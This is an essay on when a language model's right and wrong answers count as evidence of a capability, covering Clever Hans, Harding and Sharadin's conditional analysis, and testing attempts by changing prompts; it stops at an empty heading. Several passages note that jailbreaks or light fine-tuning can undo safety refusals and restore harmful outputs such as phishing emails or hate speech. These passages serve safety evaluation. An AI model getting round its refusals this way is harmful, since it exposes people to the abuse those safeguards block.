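# When a Model's Successes and Failures Count as Evidence of a Capability

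## What right and wrong answers can show about a model

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Most claims about what such a model can do rest on giving it tasks and checking whether its answers are right. Developers, regulators and users rely on the results to decide, for instance, whether a model can pass a bar exam or write a convincing phishing email. But inferring an ability from these results is less safe than it looks, as even a very easy sum can show.

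Suppose a user types "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" and the model outputs 57. The sum is correct, but a model that could not add would have given the same answer if it could repeat a number on request. A tester who changed 23 to 24 would expect to see 57 again. The answer is therefore not evidence that the model can add or that it can't, though today's leading models add two-digit numbers without trouble.

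Suppose we change one digit in the instruction, so that the prompt reads "Whatever I ask, output 58. What is 23 + 34?", and the model outputs 58. Someone who saw only the question and the answer would mark it wrong, but nobody who read the whole prompt would conclude that the model cannot add. The model correctly repeated the number it was given, and repeating explains the output better than adding does. For the same reason, the 57 was not evidence that the model can add.

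Markers often don't read the whole prompt. Companies that sell access to models commonly insert instructions before the user's first message, and the user may never see them. The stray number may come from an instruction, or from a worked example earlier in the prompt that nobody meant the model to copy.

What do a model's right and wrong answers show about whether it can do a task, given that something other than the task may have produced them? More specifically, should a model's failure to perform a task reliably count against its having the capability when some other action explains the output better? "Capability", or "ability", means what a model can do, as opposed to what it does on a given occasion. An "attempt" is an output best explained as directed at the task, whether or not it is correct. The term doesn't imply that the model has a will or intentions.

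A bookkeeper who gives a model a column of invoices and gets back a wrong total has reason not to trust it with the invoices as things stand, even if the total was not really an attempt. Whether the model can add is a separate question, and the answer affects what the bookkeeper should do next. A model that can add may need only a better prompt, while one that cannot needs a calculator or a replacement.

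### How a prompt becomes an output

A language model processes text as tokens rather than letter by letter or word by word. Tokens are short pieces of text from a fixed list called the vocabulary. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), gives the example "Leiden is beautiful in summer." One common method cuts this into seven tokens, keeping the everyday words and the full stop whole but splitting the rarer "Leiden" into "Lei" and "den". During training on a very large body of text, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that fix how it computes) so that it predicts each token better from the tokens before it.

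The trained model takes the tokens of the prompt and computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. A separate procedure then picks one token and adds it to the end of the text, and the whole computation repeats on the longer text until the output is complete.

The procedure that picks each token can always take the most probable one, in which case the same prompt should give the same output every time. More often it draws at random according to the probabilities, which engineers call sampling, and a setting called temperature controls how often the less likely tokens come up. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated given everything before it. If a correct answer takes three tokens and each has a probability of 0.9, the model will produce the full answer about 73 times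 in 100. So the same model can be right on one run and wrong on the next with nothing changed. A correct answer can also be luck. A program that ignored its prompt and drew every token with equal chance would occasionally print the correct answer to an arithmetic problem, but this wouldn't show that it could do arithmetic.

Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer. The reasoning consists of ordinary tokens, and the model computes its final answer from the prompt and the reasoning together. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) explains that this lets a model solve more problems, because many step-by-step problems take more than the single round of computation that a model of the usual design performs for each token. Users and developers can often set a budget for these "thinking" tokens, and the same model may fail on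 a hard problem with a small budget but succeed with a larger one.

### Queries, background conditions and scores

A query is one instance of a task before anyone has put it into words, such as the pair (23, 34) for addition. The tester turns the query into a prompt, which could be "What is 23 + 34?" or "What is the sum of 23 and 34?", with or without five worked examples before it. The background conditions are everything that can vary while the model and the query stay the same: the wording, the examples, the sampling, the token budget, and any tools the model can call, such as a calculator.

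The boundary between a model and its background conditions is partly a matter of convention. One workable choice is to identify the model with its parameters and the function they compute. A company's hidden instructions are then background conditions, and so is a filter that blocks certain outputs before the user sees them. Further training changes the parameters, so it produces a different model.

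A benchmark is a fixed set of queries and a rule for marking the outputs, usually by comparison with a stored correct answer. The score is most often the share of outputs marked right. If a researcher asks a model to add a thousand pairs of two-digit numbers, using the same wording each time, and 970 of the sums are correct, the score is 97%. Benchmarks are popular because two laboratories can run the same one and compare results, and because a score on a thousand queries depends much less on luck than the result of a single query does.

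Still, 97% only measures how often the model answered correctly under one set of conditions. The score would be the same whether the model got the 970 right answers by adding, by recalling sums from its training text, or by copying. The 30 misses are just as hard to interpret. Some may be slips made while adding. Others may be outputs that had nothing to do with addition, or correct sums marked wrong because the model wrote "fifty-seven" where the stored answer was "57".

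### Competence and performance

Linguists and psychologists faced the same gap between behaviour and ability long before language models existed, and their terms for it are still used. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of that language in actual situations. He held that performance would directly reflect competence only in an ideal speaker, unaffected by memory limits, distraction and shifts of attention. Real speakers make false starts and change plan halfway through a sentence, so the linguist has to infer the rules they have mastered from what they say.

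In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, the psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020) applied the distinction to machines, using an approach from research on infants. Babies who drop their toys may not know that unsupported things fall, or they may just have poor control of their hands. To test their knowledge without relying on their hands, psychologists showed infants objects resting on a surface and objects floating in mid-air. The infants stared longer at the floating ones, as if surprised, so dropping toys was poor evidence that they didn't know unsupported things fall.

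Firestone also gives a case in which a failure persisted after researchers removed a possible obstacle. Chimpanzees that grow up among English speakers do not start to speak English, but this may be because of their vocal tracts. So researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, in a human family and taught him American Sign Language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the grammar. Since signing does not depend on the vocal tract, his failure made a real inability much more likely.

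Taken together, the two cases go some way to meet the suspicion that talk of hidden competence can excuse any failure whatever. An excuse of this kind names an obstacle. A tester can take the obstacle away and look again, and if nothing improves, that excuse is used up. (Another may be waiting behind it, so the matter is seldom closed for good.)

Millière and Rathkopf avoid the word "knowledge", which is awkward for language models because whether they know anything is part of the dispute. They define performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. They illustrate the difference with a student who cheats and passes a test without the competence it is meant to measure, and another who has the knowledge but fails out of anxiety. They argue that researchers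 on language models are alert to the first kind of case but tend to forget the second, and so doubt successes far more readily than failures. Millière and Rathkopf suspect that the motive is respectable, a wish not to see human qualities in a machine without good evidence, but they still regard the uneven treatment as a bias.

That seems right, as long as "ideal conditions" doesn't just mean whatever yields the highest score. By that definition, the prompt that tells the model to output 57 would be ideal for testing it on 23 + 34. Good conditions must remove obstacles without giving the model the answer.

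### Clever Hans

The best-known case of a test that gave away the answer involved a horse named Hans. His owner, the German mathematics teacher Wilhelm von Osten, seemed to have taught him to add, read, spell and keep track of the calendar. Hans answered by tapping a forefoot. Von Osten acted in good faith, and a commission that investigated the performances in September 1904 found no trickery. In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst reported what happened when he changed the test.

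Pfungst first kept the answer from the questioner. He held up number cards so that only the horse could see them, and Hans tapped the right number 8% of the time. When the questioner knew the number, Hans was right 98% of the time. For addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that neither man knew the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 right. After each of these trials, the men repeated the test knowing the sum, and he got 29 of 31 right. Pfungst alternated the two kinds of trial because otherwise a defender could have said that the horse was tired or that the odd procedure confused him.

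Next Pfungst put Hans in large blinders. When Hans could not see the questioner, he answered 2 of 35 questions correctly (6%). When he wore the blinders but could see the questioner, he answered 89% correctly, so discomfort from the blinders had not caused the errors. An earlier set of blinders had been too small, and in about a third of the trials with them, nobody could tell whether Hans had managed to peer round the edge. He answered 72% of these doubtful trials correctly. Von Osten had counted such trials as ones in which Hans could not see the questioner, which made it seem that the horse needed no visual help.

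Hans was watching the questioner's head. People unknowingly bent forward very slightly after asking a question, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the expected number, their heads jerked up a little, and he stopped. Pfungst confirmed that Hans was responding to these movements by making them deliberately. He asked Hans for 3 plus 4 but stayed bent until the count reached 14, and Hans tapped 14. The questioner had been supplying the number, much as the user's prompt supplies the 57.

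Pfungst concluded that Hans could not read, count or calculate. Once Pfungst had explained the right answers, they lost their value as evidence that Hans could. Even the few that Hans gave without help counted for little when the answer was 3, because he tapped 3 on all sorts of occasions. The wrong answers by themselves are weak evidence that he could not add. He tapped 14 because he was following someone's head movements, not because he got a sum wrong. In the blinders, he strained to get the questioner back into view, which suggests that he was still looking for his signal rather than counting badly. The conclusion that Hans could not add is reasonable, but it rests mainly on the lack of any remaining evidence that he could.

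### The two errors and what they cost

Someone who reads marked answers carelessly can credit a model with an ability it lacks, as von Osten did with his horse. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a modern case, in which researchers trained a model on records of taxi rides in Manhattan. It predicted the next turn of a route almost perfectly. When the researchers introduced unusual but possible detours, its performance collapsed, and the street map they reconstructed from its predictions was full of streets that could not exist. Its high score had not shown that it could navigate around a closed road.

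The opposite error is to conclude that a model lacks an ability it has, which can harm people who never used the model. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests. Suppose a safety tester asks such a model for a phishing email, gets a refusal, and records that the model cannot write one. The refusal doesn't show this, because the model did not try to write the email and fail. Users have repeatedly found wordings, known as jailbreaks, that get a model to produce what it had refused to. If the developer relies on the tester's note and releases the model with no further safeguard, people who receive phishing emails written by the model may be the first to discover the mistake.

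## Theory: a capability as success on real attempts

Testers need a rule for deciding which outputs count as evidence. Without one, a tester might record a refusal as an inability, or credit a model with addition when it only copied the number 57. The rule depends on what it means for a model to be able to do something. Harding and Sharadin's *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024) takes its answer from an old philosophical debate about what people can do. Roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task when it "tried". Much of the paper is about defining "trying" in a way that fits a program.

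Harding and Sharadin's running example is a man called Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. A tester could show him some genuine vases and some fakes and ask which are which. Each vase is a query, and Kevin succeeds when his verdict matches what the tester already knows. The tester could instead ask him to list the features that give a forgery away. Harding and Sharadin call a choice of queries together with a standard of success an operationalisation construct. A poor choice undermines any conclusion drawn from the results. If the vases all come from the Yuan dynasty, Kevin's score is evidence about his ability with Ming vases only to the extent that the two kinds are alike.

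### Three requirements

The simplest test would give Kevin one vase, or a model one query, and take a success to show ability and a failure to show inability. Harding and Sharadin use the faults of this test to work out what a better account needs.

A single success can be luck. Kevin might correctly call one fake a forgery just by guessing. Harding and Sharadin illustrate the problem with UNIFORM, a program that ignores its prompt and draws every token with equal probability. If its vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and "57" is one of them, it will open its answer to 23 + 34 with 57 about 20 times in a million runs. It also has some chance of producing any text that any language model has ever produced. If one success were enough for a capability, UNIFORM could add, translate Homer and prove theorems, though it can actually do almost nothing. So an account of capability should treat more reliable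 success as stronger evidence.

The reliability needed to credit a model with a capability depends on the task. A developer may worry about hate speech if a model produces it in any situation, and some researchers accept one success in many tries as enough. By contrast, *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts a model as capable of solving a problem only if its chance of success exceeds a fixed lower bound, which excludes lucky guesses. Failures can also result from bad luck. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats one failed item as an observation rather than a diagnosis, since ambiguous wording or a fault in the software that reads the answers could have caused it.

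A second requirement is that an account of capability distinguish competence from performance, so that a capability can stay the same when performance changes. Kevin doesn't lose his ability to spot forgeries when somebody dims the lights. Similarly, a model's scores can change a lot while its parameters stay the same. Scores rise when the prompt includes worked examples or an instruction to reason step by step. Harding and Sharadin cite researchers who improved models' scores on a set of abstract puzzles just by changing how the text was split into tokens. Van Duijn and colleagues mention a model that could not answer a psychological test in the required format, although the probabilities it gave to the possible answers suggested that it had the competence.

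Reliability alone does not meet the third requirement, which Harding and Sharadin call non-coincidence. Suppose Kevin gets nearly every vase right. He may have memorised the whole collection and its labels beforehand. Or he may be calling the battered vases fakes, in a collection where the battered ones happen to be the fakes. In either case he would keep giving right answers on more vases from the same collection, so testing him on them would not show that he can tell which vases are fake.

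This complaint would not apply if Kevin's rule of thumb gave the right verdict on every possible vase. Harding and Sharadin would then say that he can detect forgeries and that the rule is how he does it. A success can be a coincidence only if the rule would give the wrong verdict in some possible case. Using a method nobody teaches in school therefore counts against a model's arithmetic only if the method would go wrong on sums the capability is supposed to cover.

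### The orthodox analysis and a prompt that defeats it

A natural definition that meets the first two requirements is that a model can do a task if and only if it reliably succeeds across the queries for that task under at least one set of background conditions. Harding and Sharadin call this the orthodox analysis, after a standard account of the word "can", and they think most people who build and test models work with something like it. UNIFORM does not meet this definition, because no conditions make it reliable. A model that fails under one prompt can still meet it, because a better prompt may exist.

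Recent technical papers define capabilities in broadly similar ways. Under the definition in *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), a model has a capability only if its average success across a range of queries and prompts stays well above a baseline and holds up when the wording changes slightly. Averaging over prompts is stricter than looking for the best one. But like the orthodox definition, this one doesn't specify how the model must arrive at its right answers.

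The orthodox analysis puts no restriction on the rule that turns queries into prompts, so the rule can supply the answers. Suppose the rule adds each pair of numbers and writes "Whatever I ask, output" followed by the sum and then the question. For the pair (23, 34), the prompt would contain 57. A model that can copy a number will then get every sum right, so the orthodox analysis implies that it can add, even though whoever wrote the prompts did the adding. Requiring 100% reliability or testing on new pairs doesn't rule this out, because the rule supplies the answer for every pair.

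Philosophers had already found the orthodox account too weak for people. *Agentive Modals* (Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan, 2016) describes a small child, Susie, who has never got a dart to stick in the board but says she can hit the bullseye on her next throw. Nothing about her body or the room rules out a bullseye, so if "can" means only that success is compatible with such facts, she is right. Considering only normal situations doesn't help, because it would be just as abnormal for Susie to say "The world is everything that is the case", a line of philosophy she has never heard, yet she can say it. The difference is that if she tried, she would succeed in saying the sentence but would almost certainly miss the bullseye.

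### The conditional analysis

The idea that abilities depend on what would happen if someone tried goes back at least to G. E. Moore. He proposed in 1912 that a person can do something, in the sense that matters for free will, if she would do it if she chose to, as Kittle (2023) recounts in *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals*. Critics pointed out that people do many things without choosing to, and later versions replaced "choose" with "try". On the resulting conditional analysis, you can do something if and only if you would do it if you tried.

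Harding and Sharadin add this conditional to the orthodox analysis. Write M for the model and φ for the task, with the operationalisation construct already fixed. Their definition is then:

*M is able to do φ if and only if there is some set of background conditions under which the following holds reliably across queries: if the best explanation of M's output is that it is directed at φ, then M succeeds at φ.*

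The clause about the best explanation plays the role that "trying" plays for humans. Explaining an output by what it is directed at means explaining it by a goal, as when we say that someone is rummaging in a bag to find her keys. Such an explanation is justified by its predictions about what would happen if things were different (she would stop rummaging if you handed her the keys). For a model, the tester changes the input and checks whether the output follows the task, though this procedure has its own difficulties.

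An output is not an attempt at φ if another action explains it better. Repeating a number better explains the model's outputs on the rigged prompts, so none of them is evidence that the model can add.

A model can attempt a task and fail. Suppose a model adds the digits in each column but never carries, so it answers 52 to 27 + 35. Its answer changes when the numbers change and stays the same when "plus" replaces the plus sign. The best explanation of this behavior is that the model is adding, but badly. Its wrong answers are failed attempts, which are exactly the outputs that should count as evidence against the capability.

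The definition also separates changes in whether a model attempts a task from changes in whether its attempts succeed, which a single score combines. Harding and Sharadin suggest that worked examples in a prompt serve partly to get the model to attempt the intended task. An instruction to reason step by step mostly raises the chance that an attempt succeeds. Safety training can change only what the model attempts. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts a model towards outputs that people prefer, makes it much less likely to produce hate speech. Harding and Sharadin think the capability usually survives, because this training changes the model relatively little and because jailbreaks and small amounts of further training easily undo its effects.

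Suppose a model attempts a harmful task on half of all requests and succeeds in 90% of its attempts, so that 45% of requests end in harm. Safety training then cuts attempts to one request in a thousand, and harm falls to 0.09% of requests. But the model still succeeds in 90% of its attempts, so anyone who finds a way to restore the attempts can use the full capability again. Harding and Sharadin recommend measuring how often a model attempts a task as well as whether it can do it.

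### The protocol, and which answers count

Harding and Sharadin turn the definition into a procedure of five steps:

1. Choose an operationalisation construct for the task and generate many queries from it.
2. Choose several sets of background conditions, and carry out steps 3 and 4 under each.
3. Turn every query into a prompt, run the prompt through the model and keep the output.
4. Test whether each output is an attempt at the task, using a test chosen in advance, and throw away the outputs that are not.
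5. If there is some set of conditions under which the model reliably succeeds on the queries it attempts, it has the capability. If there is no such set, it lacks it.

The fourth step differs from ordinary benchmark scoring, which counts every output. Here the tester first removes outputs that were not attempts at the task. An "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false, which in this case means that the model attempts the task and fails. A wrong answer that was not an attempt therefore doesn't show the conditional to be false. The tester also discards right answers that were not attempts, because they don't show what happens when the model attempts the task.

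Two imaginary models are each given 1,000 sums. The first gets 700 right and 300 wrong, but 100 of the right answers and 280 of the wrong ones are copies of a stray number in the prompt. Without the copies, it made 620 real attempts and got 600 right, so its score rises from 70% to about 97%. The second model gets 900 right and 100 wrong, but 800 of its right answers are copies. It made 200 real attempts and got 100 right, so its score falls from 90% to 50%. The second model therefore looks better at addition on raw scores but much worse when only real attempts are counted.

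So a model's successes and failures count as evidence about whether it has a capability only when they were real attempts. A model can have the capability and still fail some attempts, because the definition requires it to succeed reliably, not every time. The definition also requires success under only one suitable set of conditions, so a model that attempts long sums and fails when it must answer immediately may still have the capability if it succeeds when it can write out its working. Failed attempts count against the capability when they persist under the best conditions a tester can find.

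The science of testing people also leads to this result. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that inferring a capability from a score requires a theory of what it means to be capable, and they borrow several such theories from psychometrics. One of them gives each question a slip probability *s*, the chance that someone with the necessary skills answers wrongly, and a guess probability *g*, the chance that someone without them answers correctly, by luck or by a shortcut. By Bayes' rule, a correct answer multiplies the odds that the test-taker has the skills by (1 − *s*)/*g*, and a wrong answer multiplies them by *s*/(1 − *g*). If *s* is 0.05 and *g* is 0.01 for an ordinary arithmetic problem, a correct answer multiplies the odds by 95 and a wrong answer divides them by about 20.

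Now suppose the prompt tells the model to answer 57 to 23 + 34, and the model will obey whether or not it can add. The chance of a right answer is 1 with or without the skill, so a right answer multiplies the odds by 1. If the prompt tells it to answer 58 instead, *s* is 1 and *g* is 0, so the wrong answer also multiplies the odds by 1. Neither output is evidence about whether the model can add, so it is fair to discard both.

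Psychometric theories usually treat slips as random noise that averages out over many questions. Jo and Wilson object that models' errors often shift systematically with wording, settings and context. If the same stray instruction makes a thousand answers wrong in the same way, averaging them doesn't remove the error.

The protocol also matters for comparing models. Harding and Sharadin argue that giving two models identical prompts can be unfair, because a prompt may hinder one model more than the other, much as bad lighting would handicap Kevin more than a rival with better eyesight. They would let each model work under the conditions that suit it best. The protocol's fourth step prevents anyone from creating those conditions by putting answers in the prompt. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, have since drawn on Harding and Sharadin's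 vocabulary for describing tests, asking evaluators to state exactly which system they tested and under what background conditions.

### Putts, rackets and miners

The simple conditional analysis has a poor reputation among philosophers, but some of the standard counterexamples do little damage to Harding and Sharadin's version of it. *Abilities* (2010), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a good golfer who misses an easy putt. She tried and failed, so it is false that she would have succeeded if she had tried, yet she surely can make such putts. This example refutes a definition based on a single attempt, but not one that requires reliable success over many attempts.

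Jaster (2020), in *Agents' Abilities*, applies the same lesson to human ability. On her success view, someone has an ability if she succeeds in a large enough proportion of the relevant possible situations in which she intends to act. Harding and Sharadin's account is similar but replaces the intention with "the best explanation of the output". Using proportions also allows ability to come in degrees, so one player can be better at putting than another. It also means that a hopeless darts player who hits the bullseye once in a lifetime doesn't count as having the ability to hit it.

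The word "can" is also ambiguous. J. L. Austin observed in the 1950s that we sometimes use it for an ability, sometimes for an opportunity and sometimes for both. A trained tennis player with no racket has the ability to serve but not the opportunity. Harding and Sharadin say that a model behind a perfect filter, which stops any harmful text from reaching the public, keeps its general ability to write such text but lacks the ability as deployed. The distinction also applies to Kevin, who has no general ability to spot forgeries but could earn a living at an auction house that only shows him vases he has memorised. Which sense matters depends on whether one is asking about this product or about everything that could be done with the model.

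A case from Schwarz, in *An argument against conditional accounts of ability*, is harder to dismiss. Ten miners are trapped in one of two shafts as the water rises. You can block only one shaft, and you don't know which one they are in. You happen to like the letter A, so if you tried to save them you would block shaft A, which is where they are. Bob is in the same position, except that he prefers B. The conditional analysis implies that you can save the miners and Bob cannot. Schwarz sees no useful sense of "can" in which this is true, and he argues that Jaster's theory has the same problem.

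Two models that know no chemistry could differ like this on a true-or-false question if one tends to answer "true" and the other "false". One would get the question right and the other wrong only because of these tendencies. Over many questions the difference averages out, provided that "true" and "false" are correct equally often. Harding and Sharadin's account therefore handles Schwarz's case when the capability is general and the tester has balanced the questions. If the correct answer is "true" nine times in ten, a tendency to say "true" can look like knowledge, and the tester has to notice that "saying true" explains the outputs better than "answering the question" does.

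### Models that never make the attempt

The most serious objection concerns an agent that would succeed if it tried but cannot try. In Keith Lehrer's classic example from 1968, someone offers Larry a bowl of red sweets. He has a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood, and he cannot bring himself to reach for one. If he tried to take one, he would succeed, since his arm works. So the conditional is true, but it seems wrong to say that Larry can take a sweet.

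Harding and Sharadin describe the machine version themselves. Suppose safety training worked so well that no prompt could get a model to attempt hate speech. We would probably want to say that training had removed the ability. But it may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, in which case their definition seems to imply that it still has the ability.

They reply first that "if the model tried to produce hate speech, it would" may not be definitely true or false, because "trying" means so little here. Second, they adopt an amendment from Mandelkern and colleagues, who hold that a person can do something if there is some action practically available to her, and she would do the thing if she tried that action. Roughly, an action is available if she could reasonably decide to do it. Larry's phobia is supposed to make reaching for the sweets unavailable to him.

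The philosopher Roderick Chisholm had already added a condition of this kind in 1967, requiring that nothing make it causally impossible for the person to try. Kittle thinks that earlier condition is much too weak and that the newer one fails as well. Larry might not know that he has a phobia, so he could reasonably decide to take a sweet and still be unable to reach for it. Kearl and Wallace, in *Agentive Modals and Agentive Modality*, make the same point with a woman whose therapist has misled her about her aversion.

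Kittle sees a circularity behind these cases. On most such theories, trying to do something is just acting, described in a way that leaves open whether one succeeds, rather than a separate mental event that comes before acting. Asking whether Larry can try is then asking what Larry can do, which is the question the theory was meant to answer. Kearl and Wallace agree that conditional accounts take some abilities for granted, but they find this tolerable in a theory of when we correctly say that someone "can" do something. They consider it a defect only in a theory that claims to explain what abilities ultimately are.

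That distinction helps Harding and Sharadin, who want a way to settle claims about models and don't need to resolve the metaphysics. They propose to measure how available an action is to a model by the total probability of all the outputs that would count as performing it, a measure we lack in Larry's case. One can estimate this probability without first deciding what the model is able to do, so circularity is less of a threat. If attempts at hate speech have zero probability under any conditions, hate speech is not available, and the perfectly trained model lacks the ability.

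As stated, however, the amendment would again count the copied 57 as a success at addition. Under the rigged prompts, repeating a number is an action available to the model. If it tries to repeat the number, it will output the correct sum, and if success means matching the stored answer, the amendment implies that the model can add. A narrower repair would keep the original definition and also require that attempts *at the task itself* have more than a negligible probability under the conditions in question.

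Some such minimum is necessary anyway. UNIFORM never attempts addition, since its outputs have nothing to do with its inputs. A tester who followed the protocol would discard all of its outputs and be left with no failed attempts. Read too literally, the fifth step would then give UNIFORM a perfect record. An empty record should count as no evidence, and a nearly empty one as very little. Harding and Sharadin likewise regard a verdict as more trustworthy the more queries the model has attempted, and they warn against crediting it with a capability when its attempts cover only a narrow range.

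The attempts must be a fair sample of the queries, as well as a large enough one. Suppose a model attempts 30 sums out of 1,000 and gets all 30 right. That is decent evidence of the capability if the 30 are a fair sample. But if the model attempts only single-digit sums and answers the others with a joke, its record is no evidence of whether it can add larger numbers. A tester should report how many outputs were discarded and which queries they came from, and should look for conditions that produce more attempts. If the tester can't find any, Harding and Sharadin suggest examining the model's internal states.

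### How much "trying" has to mean

It may seem odd to define a model's capabilities by its attempts when a model perhaps cannot try at all. Kittle raises this kind of objection to conditional theories in general, pointing out that an asteroid can cause a mass extinction without trying to do anything. Mandelkern and colleagues respond to similar cases by broadening what counts as trying, so that a flower may try to follow the sun, or by attributing the trying to someone else, such as the person who operates a lift. Neither response works for the asteroid.

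Harding and Sharadin's theory doesn't need to cover asteroids. They use "trying" as a convenient label for their condition about the best explanation, and say that nothing depends on whether the label is apt. They take no position on whether models are agents. Their theory requires that "it was adding" sometimes predicts a model's outputs better than "it was copying" does, and the same can be true of a pocket calculator's outputs.

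One drawback of such a thin notion is that behaviour may not settle which of two explanations is best. If two capabilities would produce the same outputs under all conditions, no behavioural test can separate them. Harding and Sharadin give the example of genuinely understanding language versus being sensitive to which words tend to occur together. To guard against "it wasn't really trying" becoming an excuse for every failure, the protocol makes the tester choose the test for attempts before seeing the results. A defender who can't name an alternative action that predicts what the model will do next also has no grounds for throwing out its wrong answers.

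### Light fine-tuning as a rival criterion

Some AI researchers say that a model has a capability if light fine-tuning brings it out, a criterion not stated in terms of attempts. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a chosen set of examples, and it is light when it uses very little data or computing power compared with the original training. A few hundred examples seem too few to teach a hard skill from nothing, so if the skill appears after training on them, the model probably had most of it already.

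The criterion is attractive for testing dangerous capabilities. If a model refuses to write phishing emails, a tester can train the refusal away in an afternoon and see what the model writes, rather than search for a prompt that gets past the refusal.

Defining a capability as what a model can do after light training has weaknesses, though. Strictly speaking, the trained model is a different model from the one in question. It is also unclear how much training counts as light, since a model may learn a simple skill from only a few dozen examples. *The Master Key Hypothesis* instead calls a capability latent if prompting or steering (adjusting a model's internal activity as it runs) can elicit it, and absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. A skill that appears only after a hundred training examples would be present under the light-training definition but absent under this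 one.

Fine-tuning also doesn't rule out coincidental success. The extra training may teach the model a shortcut that works on the test, so the tester still has to ask whether the new successes come from real attempts. Nor does failure after fine-tuning prove that the capability is absent. Part of the model might solve the task and pass the result to other computations, even if a little training couldn't get the model to output it, much as people rely on knowledge they can't put into words.

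Harding and Sharadin give fine-tuning a more modest role, as indirect evidence about the original model, which seems the better way to use it. If very little computation is enough to bring a skill out, the model probably had it before, and the amount needed could serve as a measure of how hard the skill is to elicit. The two approaches still differ on the perfectly trained model that produces no hate speech under any prompt. If an hour of fine-tuning would restore its hate speech, the model has the capability on the fine-tuning criterion but lacks it on the conditional analysis with a minimum of attempts. The conditional analysis describes what users can get out of the model when a company keeps the parameters private. Once the parameters are free to download, anyone can do the fine-tuning, so the fine-tuning criterion is the one to use for planning.

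## How changing the input separates two explanations

A tester who plans to discard every output that wasn't a real attempt needs a way to recognise attempts. Harding and Sharadin propose a behavioural test, which uses only the model's inputs and outputs. The tester changes the prompt in a way that matters to the task and checks that the output changes. The tester also makes a change that doesn't matter to the task and checks that the output stays the same. The original output counts as directed at the task if and only if the model passes both checks.

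A change is relevant if it alters the query. If a model is asked to add 23 and 34, replacing 23 with 24 is relevant to addition because the model now has a different pair of numbers to add. Rewording the question as "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" is irrelevant because the pair is still (23, 34).

Neither check requires a right answer, so a failed attempt can pass both. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) describes a person who always lines up a map of Toronto the opposite way to the compass. This person reliably gets lost but is still navigating by the map.

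Software engineers call the general method metamorphic testing. It helps when they don't know the right output for an input but do know how the outputs for two related inputs should compare. As *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the engineer checks the relation between the outputs instead of marking each one. Engineers do this to find faults, but Harding and Sharadin want to know which action a model is performing. They therefore need input changes that would lead to different outputs depending on which of two candidate actions the model is performing.

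### Three ways to arrive at 57

In the earlier example, the model was given the prompt "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" and output 57. It may have added the numbers, repeated the 57 from the prompt, or picked a random number from 50 to 60 that happened to be 57. Harding and Sharadin take the random choice from a separate prompt, which tells the model to output a random number between 50 and 60 whatever the user asks. The table shows what to expect from each action after a single change to the prompt.

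| Change to the prompt | Adding | Repeating the requested number | Picking at random from 50 to 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 becomes 24 | 58 | 57 | Any number from 50 to 60; 57 one time in eleven |
| "+" becomes "plus" | 57 | 57 | Any number from 50 to 60; 57 one time in eleven |
| 57 in the instruction becomes 61 | 57 | 61 | Any number from 50 to 60; never 61 |

Changing 23 to 24 separates adding from repeating. It is a poor check on random picking, because a random picker will give a new number ten times in eleven and so appear to respond to the sum. Replacing "+" with "plus" can't separate adding from repeating, but it is a better check on random picking, because a random picker will probably change its answer even though the sum is the same.

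Changing the 57 in the instruction to 61 is relevant to repeating the number but not to adding, so a tester has to say which action a change is relevant to. If the output becomes 61, the tester learns that the model wasn't adding and also has evidence that it was repeating, because only repeating predicted 61. Changing the number to 59 would have been a worse test, since a model picking at random outputs 59 one time in eleven.

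### How often a random picker repeats itself

Suppose a tester rewords the question three times and gets 57 each time. If the model were guessing among the eleven integers from 50 to 60, each equally likely, the chance of three more 57s would be 1/11 × 1/11 × 1/11, or 1 in 1,331. A model that could add reliably would almost always give three more 57s. Three unchanged answers would nearly rule out this kind of random guessing.

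Language models don't pick numbers evenly, however. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for a random integer from 1 to 100 and got 42 in 78% of 200 calls. A model that picked 57 as often would give it three times in a row with probability 0.78³, or about 47%. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, calculated such probabilities from models' scores instead of counting samples. Google's small Gemma 3 4B model, asked for a random integer from 1 to 30, gave 17 a probability of 1.000 when its reply had to begin with "Answer:". A model like that could give the same number after every irrelevant change to the prompt while only picking a "random" number. 57 may well be a favourite, since *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (2025) found that the older GPT-3.5 Turbo preferred 47 and 57.

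A better check for random picking is to change something the pick depends on. If the prompt asks for a random number between 50 and 60, the tester can change the range to 70 to 80. A model that is adding will still output 57, but one that is picking a number and follows the instruction must output a number in the new range, even if it always picked 57 before.

Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o to choose A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%, and it chose A every time. It could have been responding to the instruction, or it could have had a habit of saying A. When they swapped the percentages, it switched to B, so it was responding to the instruction even though it never produced the requested mixture.

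The tester should also run each version in a new conversation. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) found that models trained to follow instructions and human preferences avoid repeating numbers within a single sequence. If all the rewordings came in one conversation, a picker might change its answer to avoid repeating a number, and a repeater could copy a 57 from an earlier reply.

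### What one good change is worth

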